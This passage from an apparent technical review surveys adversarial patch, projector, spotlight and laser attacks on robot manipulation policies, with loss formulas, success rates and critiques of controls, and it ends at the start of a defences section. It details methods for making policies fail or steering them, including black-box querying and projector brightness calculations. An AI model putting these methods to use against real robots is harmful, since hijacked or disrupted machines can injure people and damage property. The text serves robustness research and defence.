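Designers can also put computed patterns on the objects themselves, to help a network that they can't retrain. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Unadversarial Examples* (2021), reversed the sign of the usual attack on a classifier:

$$\delta_{\text{unadv}}=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

$\Delta$ is the set of changes the designer can make, such as a sticker of a certain size. The designer minimises the loss to produce a sticker that makes the network more confident of the correct label $y$. An attacker would maximise the same loss.

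A sticker covering a twentieth of the image raised a standard photo classifier's accuracy by 26.3 percentage points, and by an average of 31.7 points when the images had fog, blur or other damage. Printed stickers also worked. In phone photographs taken from many angles, a classifier recognised a toy racing car 22% of the time without its sticker and 83% with it. For a coffee pot, the rate rose from 39% to 56%. In simulation, a drone landed faster and more reliably on a pad with a computed texture.

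Salman and colleagues also put stickers on images of the wrong class. On small test images, the classifier predicted the object's class 60.3% of the time and the sticker's class 31.2% of the time. The stickers had been optimised only on matching objects, so they were not designed to override the object's class. A patch meant to mislead is optimised to do so against many different backgrounds.

The standard texture of a simulated jet was hard to see, so the researchers also tried a hand-made white one. The classifier did worse on the white jet than on the standard one, and best on the jet with the computed texture. Features that make an object easy for people to see can fail to help a network recognise it, so judging by eye which board will attract a gripper may also be unreliable.

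Salman and colleagues compared their stickers with QR codes, patches of random noise and the training image that was easiest for the classifier. QR codes aren't quite the control that the checkerboard needs, because they help only if the system has software to read them and nothing covers them, whereas a computed sticker adds to what the network already recognises. The noise patches are closer, but the tests measured only how the classifier labelled images and didn't involve a robot arm.

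### Computed and hand-made decoys

An experimenter could measure how much optimisation adds to the attraction by putting the same bottle in the same places with a checkerboard or random texture on it, and counting how often the gripper went there. Neither of the robot studies above reports this control. Lee and colleagues compare computed textures with one another, and Li and colleagues compare their pattern with no pattern and with simpler ways of masking the hand.

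The untargeted texture partly substitutes for a control pattern such as a checkerboard. The gripper went to the strangely coloured bottle in only one of 2,500 trials, so an unfamiliar object nearby isn't enough to explain the attraction for this policy. But the texture was optimised to push movements away from normal in any direction that worked, which may have steered the gripper away from the bottle, and a checkerboard would not have this bias.

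Chen and colleagues' noise patch and the random cloths in *RefCloth* are proper hand-made controls for harm, but not for attraction. The flat decoy at steep angles showed that one can occur without the other.

Testing a bottle with a checkerboard texture in Lee and colleagues' setup would show how much the attraction depends on optimisation for their policy. If the checkerboard bottle drew the gripper in 30% of episodes, an ordinary pattern made without access to the network would be more than a third as effective as the optimised one. A rate near zero would mean that the attraction comes almost entirely from the optimisation.

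## Printed patches against vision-language-action models

Lee and colleagues' texture attracts the gripper because their loss rewards movement towards the bottle. Most patches computed against VLAs are meant only to make the robot fail, though a few are meant to control which object it mishandles or which way it moves. Nearly all the published results come from simulation, and in most of those trials software pasted the patch straight into the camera image, although people usually describe the patches as printed.

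Most of the trials use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks each. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary the layout, the objects and the goal respectively, and the Long suite has longer tasks with several steps.

### Pushing the arm off course

Because switching to a neighbouring bin barely changes OpenVLA's movement, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, based their losses on the size of the error. For each number $i$ in the movement, their main loss finds the end of the allowed range that is further from the correct value, $y^i_{\text{far}}$, and pulls the policy's output towards it:

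$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_i\Big(\sum_b p^i_b\,y_b - y^i_{\text{far}}\Big)^2$$

Here $p^i_b$ is the probability the policy gives bin $b$, and $y_b$ is that bin's value, so the inner sum is the policy's average choice. If the correct movement is slightly to the left, the patch makes the policy move the arm hard to the right.

A second loss penalises any movement in the same direction as the correct one. A third, targeted loss pulls the output to a value the attacker chooses. In the tests this value was zero, which should stop the arm from moving along the chosen axis.

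All three attacks need white-box access to the model. Wang and colleagues pasted each patch into the image where it covered neither the robot nor the objects, and ran 500 attempts per suite. The table shows how often four versions of OpenVLA failed when the attack targeted the three numbers that set the gripper's position.

| Patch | Failures, patch computed on a simulation-trained policy (%) | Failures, patch computed on a policy trained on real robots (%) |
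|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Random noise | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Standard attack on classifiers | 99.5 | 78.8 |
| Largest error | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong direction | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Targeted (zero movement) | 100 | 86.6 |

Both columns report simulated trials. The paper labels the last one "physical" because of the recordings used to train the policy on which the attacker computed the patch.

The standard classifier attack, which only pushes the policy away from the correct bin, already caused 99.5% of attempts to fail in the first column. A loss designed for robots therefore adds little when the attacker can use a policy trained on the same benchmark. Such a loss helps more in the last column, although the wrong-direction loss did worse than the classifier attack in both columns.

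The effect of a patch also depends on what the task requires. When the attack held one of the gripper's rotations at zero, only 67.6% of attempts failed, probably because many of the tasks don't need that rotation.

Some of the patches look like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policies rely on how the arm looks because they learned from too few robots and camera positions. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that removing the robot from the image hurt OpenVLA's performance more than painting over the target object. Such a patch might mislead a policy about where its own arm is, rather than show it a false object to grasp, but the only evidence so far is the visual resemblance.

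### Computing a patch from the start of a task

These attacks assume that the attacker can collect images from whole attempts. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, by a different group (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), limits the attacker to the first 10 to 40 frames of attempts that could last 220 to 520 steps. The attacker must then compute one patch that stays in place for the rest of the attempt. The attacker can't alter the policy but can use its internal information, including attention maps.

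The method first places the patch on the small square of the last observed frame that gets the most attention weight from the words of the instruction. It then optimises the pixels to move the policy's attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from where it was, and to turn the arm towards whichever of 100 candidate directions would bend its path most sharply.

The average attack success rate against OpenVLA across the four suites was 59% with 10 frames and 81% with 30, and it did not improve with 40. The three losses from the 2024 study reached only 55% to 57% with the same 40 frames. The near-perfect results in that study therefore probably depended partly on using more data from the task, although other settings may have differed too.

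In these simulated trials, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues superimposed the patch on the camera frames. They also tested the method on real robots. They describe the shift in attention as only a proxy for a change in the policy's target.

### Are flow-matching policies harder to attack?

A 2026 benchmark reported that π0, which uses flow matching, resisted simple visual attacks much better than OpenVLA. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that this was because earlier attacks ignored how such a policy produces its movements. Each of its $K$ steps from noise $A^0$ to a finished action chunk (ten steps for π0) follows a velocity $v_\theta$:

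$$A^{\tau+1/K} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{K}\,v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Their attack changes the velocity $v_\theta$ at the first step only. If $o_p$ is the camera input with patch $p$ in it, the attacker solves

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(A^0,o_p)-v_\theta(A^0,o)\big\|^2$$

Attacking more than the first step made the patch weaker. On π0, the attack success rate was 99.8% for the first step alone, 77.5% for the first three and 79.7% for the first five. This happened because a pixel change that increases the error at one step can reduce it at another. The gradients for the first and last steps pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35.

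Tae and Lee tested this explanation by removing the conflicting part of each gradient. The three-step and five-step attacks then reached 100%, which is good evidence that the conflict had weakened them. An attack on all ten steps improved only from 14.9% to 30.9%, so the conflict was either not fully removed or not the only problem.

The patch sits over the gripper and covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image for π0 and 8% for π0.5. The table gives the share of normally successful attempts that each patch caused to fail, which is a stricter measure than a plain failure rate. Each figure is an average over the four suites and three repetitions, with 400 attempts per repetition.

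| Patch of the same size | π0 (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Largest-error loss, adapted from the 2024 study | 13.2 | 30.5 |
| First-step loss | 99.8 | 99.3 |

The random-patch control rules out covering part of the gripper as the explanation for these failures. The optimised patch also worked on all four suites, even though Tae and Lee computed it from images of only one. The reported robustness of π0 therefore doesn't hold against an attacker who has its weights. But software pasted the patch into the wrist image, so the trials don't show that a real sticker would work.

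The robot's failure looks a little like the checkerboard case. In five attempts that Tae and Lee traced in detail, the gripper closed within the first seven steps, when it normally closes around step 46. On average, the arm then travelled about 41 centimetres with its gripper shut, and its closest approach to the object was 18.6 centimetres. Tae and Lee call this a "phantom grasp". The gripper wasn't reaching for the patch, though, because the patch stays at the same place in the wrist camera's image and would move with the gripper.

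The patch did attract the policy's attention. In one task, 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image fell on the patch's area, compared with 1.7% without the patch. High attention to a pattern is therefore poor evidence that the arm will move toward it.

### Choosing which object the robot mishandles

The attack in *One Patch, Many Policies* also lets the attacker choose which object the robot should fail to handle. The attacker computes one patch and places it beneath that object. To attack a different object, the attacker moves the patch without changing its pixels.

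The attacker needs white-box access to one policy, FastWAM. Let $H$ be its internal representation just before it produces a movement, and $H_p$ the same representation with the patch in view. One version of the loss makes the two point in directions as different as possible, by maximising

$$1-\cos(H_p,H)$$

This loss doesn't specify a wrong movement, so the same patch can be optimised on tasks that need quite different movements. The optimisation also accounts for perspective and for objects that hide part of the patch. In the trials, the simulator draws the patch as a flat sheet in the scene, and each of the two cameras captures it from its own angle.

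The table shows the success rate over 400 attempts per policy and condition. LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models like FastWAM, and OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method. The attacker used no information from any policy except FastWAM.

| Policy | No patch (%) | Random patch (%) | Optimised patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 |
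| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 50.00 |
| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 26.00 |

A patch of random colours under the object lowered FastWAM's success rate by 33 percentage points and π0's by 17, so an unoptimised pattern can considerably reduce success if it lies where the robot has to work.

To test the choice of object, the researchers used six tasks in which the robot has to handle two objects in turn. They put the patch under the second object. Only 7 of 300 attempts succeeded. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had finished with the first object, and videos showed that most failures happened while it was handling the second.

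This is suggestive, but the order in which the robot handles the objects may explain part of it. A patch that gradually disrupted the robot, regardless of where the patch was placed, would also cause more failures with the second object than the first. A better test would put the patch under the first object and check whether the robot could still handle the second.

A separate comparison of positions supports the claim more directly. The policies succeeded in 26% to 50% of attempts with the patch under the target object, compared with 50.5% to 91% when the same patch was at one of three spots on the table chosen without regard to the objects. The patch therefore does more harm near the object. But much of the control may come from the position, since patches from four other attacks also reduced success to between 11% and 47% when moved under the second object. The test didn't include a random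 patch, which would show how much a plain sheet reduces success there.

### Steering the robot

An attacker can target a particular movement by including it in the loss. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with patches that look like ordinary pictures. Their method, DURA, starts from a harmless picture and changes it with an image-generating diffusion model. At each step, the diffusion model keeps the picture looking natural, while the attack adjusts it to bring the policy's output closer to the chosen movement $a^*$.

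With white-box access, the attack uses gradients. In the black-box version, the attacker can submit images and instructions to the policy but receives only the movements it would make. The attacker tries $n$ slightly different versions of the picture, each made with its own random variation $\epsilon_k$, and measures how far each resulting movement is from $a^*$. If that distance gives a loss $L_k$, and $b$ is a reference value such as the average loss, the direction in which the loss rises is roughly proportional to

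$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(L_k-b)\,\epsilon_k$$

The attacker then changes the picture in the opposite direction. The attacker does not need a surrogate policy but must be able to query the target policy many times.

On LIBERO, the attack success rate against OpenVLA was 100% with white-box access and 86.0% with black-box access. The rate was 39.5% with an ordinary, unoptimised picture and 23.5% with no patch. A black-box version of the targeted loss from the 2024 study reached 42.3%, only 2.8 percentage points more than the ordinary picture.

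The attack is targeted, but these rates seem to count only failed tasks. The figures without a patch are identical to Wang and colleagues' failure rates for OpenVLA in all four suites, and there is no reason to expect a robot to make the attacker's chosen movement when it isn't under attack. The 100% therefore shows that the robot always failed, but does not establish that it always moved as the attacker chose. Han and colleagues also printed a patch and put it in front of a Franka arm with one fixed camera. They report that it produced the targeted behaviour on demand.

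The evidence for steering is stronger in the takeover experiments by Yin and colleagues, in which people guided robots to their own targets by switching between four patches. These were attacks on diffusion policies without a language model, with white-box access. For a movement sequence of $H$ steps, the loss for each patch is simply

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat{a}_{t,d}$$

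where $d$ is the axis of movement and $\sigma$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the direction. A patch for "left" only has to make the average movement go further left.

The patches pushed the planned movement in the intended direction for at least 98.5% of images in block pushing and drone delivery, and for 74.5% to 97.3% with a real wheeled robot, depending on how the policy generated its movements. Extra denoising steps didn't remove the bias. In block pushing, a patch covering 11% of the image still pushed the movement in that direction for 94% of images, but operators had difficulty completing the task with patches smaller than a quarter of the image.

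Yin and colleagues used software to insert their patches into the camera feed, even on the real robot, and limited how much the patches could change each pixel. They leave printed patches to future work.

### Why a patch can transfer

An attacker without the target's weights or the ability to query it has to rely on transfer. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, explain transfer by similarities in how policies represent images. Suppose a fixed matrix $A$ approximately converts the surrogate's image features $f_s$ into the target's features $f_t$:

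$$f_t(x) = f_s(x)A + e(x)$$

The term $e(x)$ is whatever the matrix fails to capture, and adding the patch changes it by at most $\varepsilon$. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the patched image gives $\Delta_t = \Delta_s A + \Delta e$, where each $\Delta$ is the change caused by the patch. It follows that

$$\|\Delta_t\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta_s\| - \varepsilon$$

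where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches or shrinks a change in any direction. With invented values of $\sigma_{\min}=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=2$, a patch that moves the surrogate's features by 10 must move the target's by at least 3. An attacker can therefore compute a patch that changes the surrogate's features as much as possible and expect some of the change to carry over.

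When Lu and colleagues compared real policies, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, and the best-matched directions were almost perfectly correlated. This makes transfer plausible but doesn't establish the guarantee, which depends on the worst-matched direction. If $A$ maps even one direction to zero, $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero and the bound is useless. A change in features may also have little effect on the robot's movement.

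The researchers computed patches on OpenVLA and pasted them into the input images of other policies, with 400 simulated attempts per condition. Their results suggest that a patch's effect on another policy depends heavily on how closely that policy is related to OpenVLA.

| Target policy | No patch: success (%) | Patch from simulation-trained OpenVLA: success (%) | Patch from OpenVLA trained on real robots: success (%) |
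|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all suites | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per suite | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

OpenVLA-OFT is built on OpenVLA, while π0 has a different design and different training data. An unoptimised patch might also cause the small drop for π0, since the larger random patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* lowered π0's success by 17 points.

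Lu and colleagues also included a term that draws the instruction's attention to the patch. Removing it barely weakened the attack, raising OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 61.5% to 62.5%. Removing the terms that change the image features raised the success rate to 85.75%, so changing those features accounts for most of the attack's transfer in this test.

Tae and Lee's patches transferred poorly even between two closely related policies. A patch computed on π0 prevented at most 8.9% of π0.5's normal successes, and one computed on π0.5 prevented 24.7% of π0's. They conclude that flow-matching policies share the weakness, but that attacking each policy requires a different patch.

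That conclusion may be too strong. *One Patch, Many Policies* adapted the same first-step loss to FastWAM and put the resulting patch under the target object. π0's success rate fell from 93% to 34.75%, compared with 76.25% for the random patch. This patch was much larger and visible to both cameras, so size and position, as well as the loss, probably affect transfer.

In most of these transfer tests, the surrogate and the target had both learned tasks from LIBERO. The exception was the OpenVLA surrogate trained on real robots, and patches made with it did less harm to both versions of OpenVLA-OFT. Someone targeting an unknown warehouse robot would often also lack a surrogate trained on the same scenes and objects as the target.

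### How much survives printing

Wang and colleagues give the clearest figure for how well a printed patch works. They ran 100 trials of grasping, placing and other manipulation on a UR10e industrial arm, with a fixed camera at shoulder height. The attack success rate was just over 43%, compared with 100% in simulation. Their results section doesn't include a failure rate for the same arm without a patch. If that rate was the same as OpenVLA's 23.5% in simulation, the patch would account for only about 20 of the 43 percentage points.

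A printed patch can be expected to lose some of its effect because a printer can't reproduce every colour, the lighting changes, and the arm may hide part of the sheet. A patch pasted into the image digitally has exact colours, and nothing covers it unless the software allows for that. Wang and colleagues rotated and skewed their patch at random while optimising it, but didn't adapt it further to the real camera.

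The trials behind the other attacks were further from or closer to a real sheet of paper, depending on how the patch reached the policy:

| Attack | Patch in the main trials | Test on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | Pasted into the image | Printed, just over 43% attack success |
| First step of flow matching | Pasted into the wrist image | None |
| Object choice | Drawn as a sheet in the simulated scene | Printed, disrupted the tasks |
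| DURA | Superimposed on the image | Printed, produced the targeted behaviour |
| Takeover | Inserted into the camera feed | Inserted into the camera feed |

The simulated sheet in *One Patch, Many Policies* is the most realistic of the digital versions because the simulator renders it in perspective and lets objects block it from view. A sticker on the gripper, as Tae and Lee propose, would avoid much of the perspective problem because it would stay in the same place in the wrist camera's image. Its colours and lighting would still differ from those of the pasted version.

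### Do any of these patches attract the gripper?

None of these experiments shows a patch attracting the gripper to itself, so that the arm follows when someone moves the patch.

The takeover patches and DURA are designed to produce a fixed movement, so the gripper would reach the patch only if the patch happened to lie in that direction. With Wang and colleagues' largest-error loss, the direction depends on the correct movement, not on where the patch is. The attacks that shift attention aren't optimized to move the gripper toward the patch either.

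Position matters most in *One Patch, Many Policies*, but there the patch lies under an object that the robot is already trying to reach, so a gripper that arrives at the patch may just be doing its task. The trials with the patch elsewhere on the table are more useful, and they suggest that the patch does not strongly attract the gripper. LaWAM still succeeded in 81% to 91% of those attempts. π0 succeeded in only about 50% with the patch in the centre, which could reflect attraction, but the study reports only task success and not where the gripper closed.

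## Projected patterns and manipulated light

A projector can put a pattern on the robot's table from across the room, change it while the robot is moving, and remove it, leaving nothing behind in the workspace, whereas someone has to carry in a printed patch and leave it where other people can find it. Because a projector can only add light, the black squares of a projected checkerboard are still lit by the room, and the pattern's contrast depends on how bright the room is.

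### Contrast and room light

Lux measures how much light falls on each unit of area. Contrast compares the brightest and darkest parts of a pattern:

$$C = \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}+L_{\min}}$$

Suppose the room lights a table at 300 lux and a projector adds 600 lux to the white squares of a checkerboard. The white squares receive 900 lux and the black ones 300, so the contrast is $(900-300)/(900+300) = 0.5$. If the room light is 3,000 lux, perhaps beside a large window, the contrast from the same projector falls to $(3600-3000)/(3600+3000)$, or about 0.09. For room light $A$ and projected light $P$, the contrast is $P/(P+2A)$.

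Unlike a projected pattern, a printed one has the same contrast in a bright room as in a dim one. If the ink reflects 5% of the light and the paper 90%, the contrast is $(0.90-0.05)/(0.90+0.05)$, or about 0.89.

The toy scorer from earlier compares the brightness variance of neighbouring windows. If the camera keeps the board's average brightness at 0.5, the border of the board scores $0.25C^2$. The printed board scores 0.20 in any room, and the mug scores 0.04.

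| Room light (lux) | Contrast of projected board | Score of its border |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 500 (office) | 0.38 | 0.035 |
| 3,000 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 18,000 (sunny day outdoors) | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

The projected board outscores the mug only if the room is darker than 450 lux. The office and outdoor light levels come from *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020), a study of patterns projected onto stop signs. *SLAP* also notes that a 2,000-lumen projector, a common office model, can light one square metre at 2,000 lux. An attacker could therefore raise the contrast by shrinking the image. Focused on half a square metre, the same projector would give 4,000 lux and a contrast of 0.4 even in the 3,000-lux room.

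The black squares of a projected board are as bright as the bare table around it, so the board's border is visible only along its white squares. The attacker can avoid this by lighting the surrounding table with an even grey and leaving the black squares dark. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) also starts from uniform light, so its patterns can make parts of an object darker as well as lighter.

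### Surfaces, shapes and cameras

The surface also changes the projected colours. Gnanasambandam and colleagues model the colour that the camera records at each point as

$$g = V\,\mathcal{M}(f) + b$$

where $f$ is the colour sent to the projector, $\mathcal{M}$ is the projector's own distortion of it, and $b$ is the contribution of the existing light. The matrix $V$ describes how the surface and camera turn projected red, green and blue into recorded red, green and blue. The attack becomes difficult when $V$ is nearly singular, which means that different projected colours look almost the same to the camera. This happens with strongly coloured surfaces, such as a bright red shirt, and with shiny ones, such as an apple. Fabric and rough materials are easier targets. On a red stop sign, Lovisotto and colleagues found that most projections looked reddish, whereas a sticker could be black or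 white.

Shape matters because a tilted surface receives less light per unit of area. At 60 degrees from face-on, the projector's 600 lux falls to 300, and the contrast in the 300-lux room drops from 0.5 to 0.33. Objects also block the beam. A robot arm reaching under an overhead projector catches part of the pattern and casts a shadow on the rest, whereas an arm reaching across a printed board only covers it.

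Automatic exposure brightens or darkens the whole image, so it leaves a projected pattern's contrast unchanged unless its brightest parts exceed the camera's range. However, a bright projection may make the camera darken the whole image, which makes the edges of even a mug outside the beam fainter.

### Patterns that appear and disappear

Lovisotto and colleagues stress that an attacker can switch a projection on for one passing vehicle and off for the next. The projection cannot be too brief, because their camera took a few frames to settle after each one appeared.

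A brief projection might be enough to stop a robot, since the robots in Wu and colleagues' experiments often failed to recover after an optimised patch disappeared. A projector could also switch between several patterns, as the operators did in Yin and colleagues' takeover experiments. Neither study used projected light, so it is unknown whether projected patterns would have the same effects.

Tests on simulated robots that navigate indoors provide some evidence that timing makes lighting attacks more effective. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) describes an attack that switches the room lights at moments chosen to turn the robot further off course, and reports that this worked even in some cases where a fixed change in lighting had little effect.

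### Early attacks on classifiers

Projector attacks began with image classifiers. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, taped a printed picture of a horse to an office wall and pointed a projector and a web camera at it. They projected a 32 by 32 grid with one coloured cell. A search procedure varied the cell's position and colour, photographed each result and kept the combinations that most reduced the classifier's confidence. Its confidence in "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. With a toy car, confidence in the correct label fell from 89% to 43%, and the classifier labelled it "truck" instead.

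Nichols and Jasper then tested figurines from ten classes with two controls, plain white light and a coloured cell in a random position. Light disrupted the classification of six figurines, but optimising the cell often added little to the effect of the controls. For the toy aeroplane, average confidence fell from 100% to 15% with white light, 11% with a random cell and 13% with the optimised one.

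Later methods modelled the projector and the surface instead of relying on trial and error. Gnanasambandam and colleagues calculated a pattern that made a classifier label a real metal stop sign as a speed limit sign. Lovisotto and colleagues made an object detector miss stop signs in up to 99% of frames, depending on the room light. *CAPAA* (2025) computes one projection to mislead several classifiers.

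Most of these patterns were computed for a single camera position, which is a serious weakness against a robot with a wrist camera. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) address this by optimising one projection over 18 views of a scene, as Lee and colleagues did over many views for their bottle texture. From 20 new camera positions per scene, their projections changed the label in 74.9% of tests, compared with 56.9% and 58.3% for two earlier methods. They produced the attacker's chosen label in only 32.0%. In a separate test, patterns optimised for one view changed the label 50.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for patterns optimised for twelve views.

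The attack leaves no trace, but it takes a lot of preparation. The attacker has to photograph the scene from 18 positions under several projections, then spend about 15 minutes building a model of it and another 30 to 45 minutes computing the pattern. A robot's workspace may well have changed by then.

### Projectors and lasers aimed at robots

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the main robot trials with real projectors and lasers. Using a method they call "Real-Sim-Real", they first recorded what each attack did to a real camera, for example by projecting pictures onto a white background or shining a laser into the lens. They then added the recorded effects to simulated camera images at three strengths and searched for settings that made vision-language-action models fail. Finally, they used those settings against a real Franka arm. The attacker needs no access to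 the policy's parameters.

Two of the attacks use lasers. One shines a strong beam into the camera until it saturates the sensor. The other switches the laser on and off rapidly while the camera reads its image row by row, which leaves coloured stripes across the picture. Both interfere with the camera rather than project a pattern onto the table.

The extended version of *Phantom Menace* (2025) simulates the projector by laying a semi-transparent picture over the camera image. The table compares the strongest simulated version with the real trials, in which the robot had to pick up a block and put it down. The simulated rates are averages over the four LIBERO suites. π0-fast is a version of π0 that produces its movements as tokens.

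| Policy | Simulation, no attack (%) | Simulation, projection (%) | Real robot, no attack | Real robot, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 39.3 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 93.3 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 84.2 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Under projection, three of the four policies lost less than 4 percentage points in simulation but almost always failed on the real robot. Xuancun Lu and colleagues describe the real and simulated results as strongly aligned, which is hard to accept for projection. A likely reason for the gap is that the semi-transparent picture used in simulation doesn't reproduce a real projector's effects on exposure, shadows and reflections. The real policies had also learned from only one hour of demonstrations in that workspace, which may have made them more fragile. Blinding the camera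 with a laser gave more consistent results, with no successes in 40 real trials and large losses in simulation.

The real trials are good evidence that projected light can stop a robot, but they don't show that the content of the picture mattered, because they included no control with plain light of the same brightness. The description of the attack covers both projecting onto the scene and projecting straight into the lens, and the results don't distinguish between them. Lu and colleagues list grasps of the wrong object among the consequences of their attacks, along with dropped objects, collisions and erratic movement, but they don't count how often each occurred.

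### A spotlight without a pattern

A plain beam can be almost as disruptive. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) aimed a coloured spotlight at a robot's workspace. They searched in simulation for the colour, intensity, height and beam width that pushed the arm furthest from its normal path and made it fail. They then tested the best red, green and blue candidates on a real SO-101, a small low-cost arm, and kept the most effective one.

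The robot had to put a red ball into a black bin. In 40 trials per condition, the spotlight reduced SmolVLA's success rate from 67.5% to zero and π0.5's from 77.5% to 25%. This happened even though both cameras had automatic exposure and colour correction switched on.

The simulated trials included randomly chosen lights, which allow a comparison with the optimised one. Each figure is SmolVLA's success rate over 500 attempts.

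| LIBERO suite | Normal light (%) | Random spotlight (%) | Optimised spotlight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0 |
| Object | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Long | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0 |

Random lights caused most of the performance loss in every suite. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the policies mainly suffer from poor generalisation, which an attacker needs little expertise to exploit. A VLA that fails under a projected checkerboard may therefore be reacting to the extra light rather than the pattern.

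In another real-world task, the robot had to choose between a red and a blue ball. The spotlight reduced SmolVLA's success rate from 78.8% to 21.3%, but the robot grasped the wrong ball in only 22.2% of the failures under attack. The light mostly disrupted the robot without redirecting it to the other ball.

### Changes that only look like lighting

An attacker with access to the camera feed can imitate a lighting change in software. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, did this on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The robot had to remove a piece of foam from a soft model of a wound, or push a needle through model tissue. The 560 trials were physical, but software applied every perturbation to the camera image, including the ones that resembled lighting changes.

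For the lighting-like attack, the researchers trained a small network to produce a change $\Delta$ for each camera image $i$. The training rewarded changes that altered the policy's movement, and added the penalty

$$\|\,i+\Delta-\mathcal{T}(i)\,\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{T}(i)$ is the same image after an ordinary adjustment, for example to brightness or contrast. The penalty keeps the altered image close to one that a change of lighting might produce. Training requires the policy's weights and its training data, but the finished network needs only 4 to 20 milliseconds per image.

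Jin and colleagues compared this attack with a fixed perturbation and with one recomputed for every image. They tested all three on π0, a diffusion policy and ACT, a smaller policy that also predicts movements in chunks. Across both tasks, the average success rate fell from 72% without an attack to 11% under attack. Random noise lowered it only to 67%. When the aim was to disrupt the robot, the lighting-like attack reduced the success rate to zero for every policy on both tasks, with ten trials for each combination.

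Attempts to steer the robot were less precise. The lighting-like attack moved the chosen joint in the intended direction, but only by 0.2% to 4.6% of its normal movement per step. Jin and colleagues suggest these small shifts add up over many steps, as the constant pull did in the toy model of the arm's path.

A projector couldn't easily reproduce this attack. It would have to calculate and display a new pattern for every camera image and keep the pattern aligned with moving instruments. It would also have to darken parts of the scene, but a projector can only add light. The results show how sensitive the policies are to changes in the image, but they are weak evidence about what a projector could do in an operating theatre.

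### Ordinary changes in room light

Not every change in lighting makes grasping policies fail. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, tested ACT, SmolVLA, π0.5 and a diffusion policy on an SO-101 arm. The robot had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. It succeeded in 20 of 40 trials at about 519 lux and in 19 of 40 at about 45 lux.

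This doesn't show that the policies can cope with dark images, because they received hardly any. The front camera's images were only 3% darker on average and the wrist camera's 19% darker. Both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically, which most likely made up for most of the missing light, although Cowling didn't repeat the trials with fixed exposure. There were also too few trials to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points in the true success rate.

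The contrast with Watanabe and colleagues' result is informative because both studies used the same type of arm, two of the same policies and automatic exposure. Automatic exposure can compensate for a uniformly darker room by brightening the whole image, but not for a spotlight, because any setting that corrects the lit area makes the rest of the table too dark. A projected pattern is also uneven, so automatic exposure would offer little protection against it. However, the two studies used different tasks and training data, and Cowling didn't test glare or hard shadows, which would be closer to a spotlight.

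### Has anyone projected a decoy?

No known published trial has projected a pattern onto a robot's work surface and measured whether the gripper goes to it. Lu and colleagues came closest with their projector trials, but they reported only whether the robot completed its task.

A projector would suit such an experiment better than a printed sheet. It could move the checkerboard from one side of the mug to the other during a reach, without anyone touching the table, and the researchers could check whether the gripper followed. A plain square of the same size could serve as a control. If the checkerboard adds 600 lux to half of its area, the plain square should add 300 lux to all of it, so that both add the same total light. Locking the camera's exposure would keep the rest of the image constant when the projector switches between the two patterns.

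## Defences: varied training, depth sensing and checks at run time

A checkerboard can draw the gripper only if the policy has learned to respond to such patterns, the pattern reaches the policy's input, and nothing stops the resulting movement. Developers can intervene at any of these points. They have mostly tested their defences on patterns computed beforehand against an undefended policy. Adaptive attackers, who know about the defence and design new patterns to get past it, are much harder to stop. Only one of the defences below, a masking method, has a proof that covers them.

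### Training with decoys that nobody picks up

The most direct remedy for a shortcut feature is to break the correlation behind it. Suppose the teacher in Dai and colleagues' cup-and-bowl example now puts the bowl in a random place in a share $q$ of the demonstrations and still reaches for the cup. If the positions of the cup and the bowl each have variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error of a policy that reaches to $w_1c + w_2b$, with weights that add up to 1, becomes

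$$2\,q\,w_2^2\,\sigma^2$$

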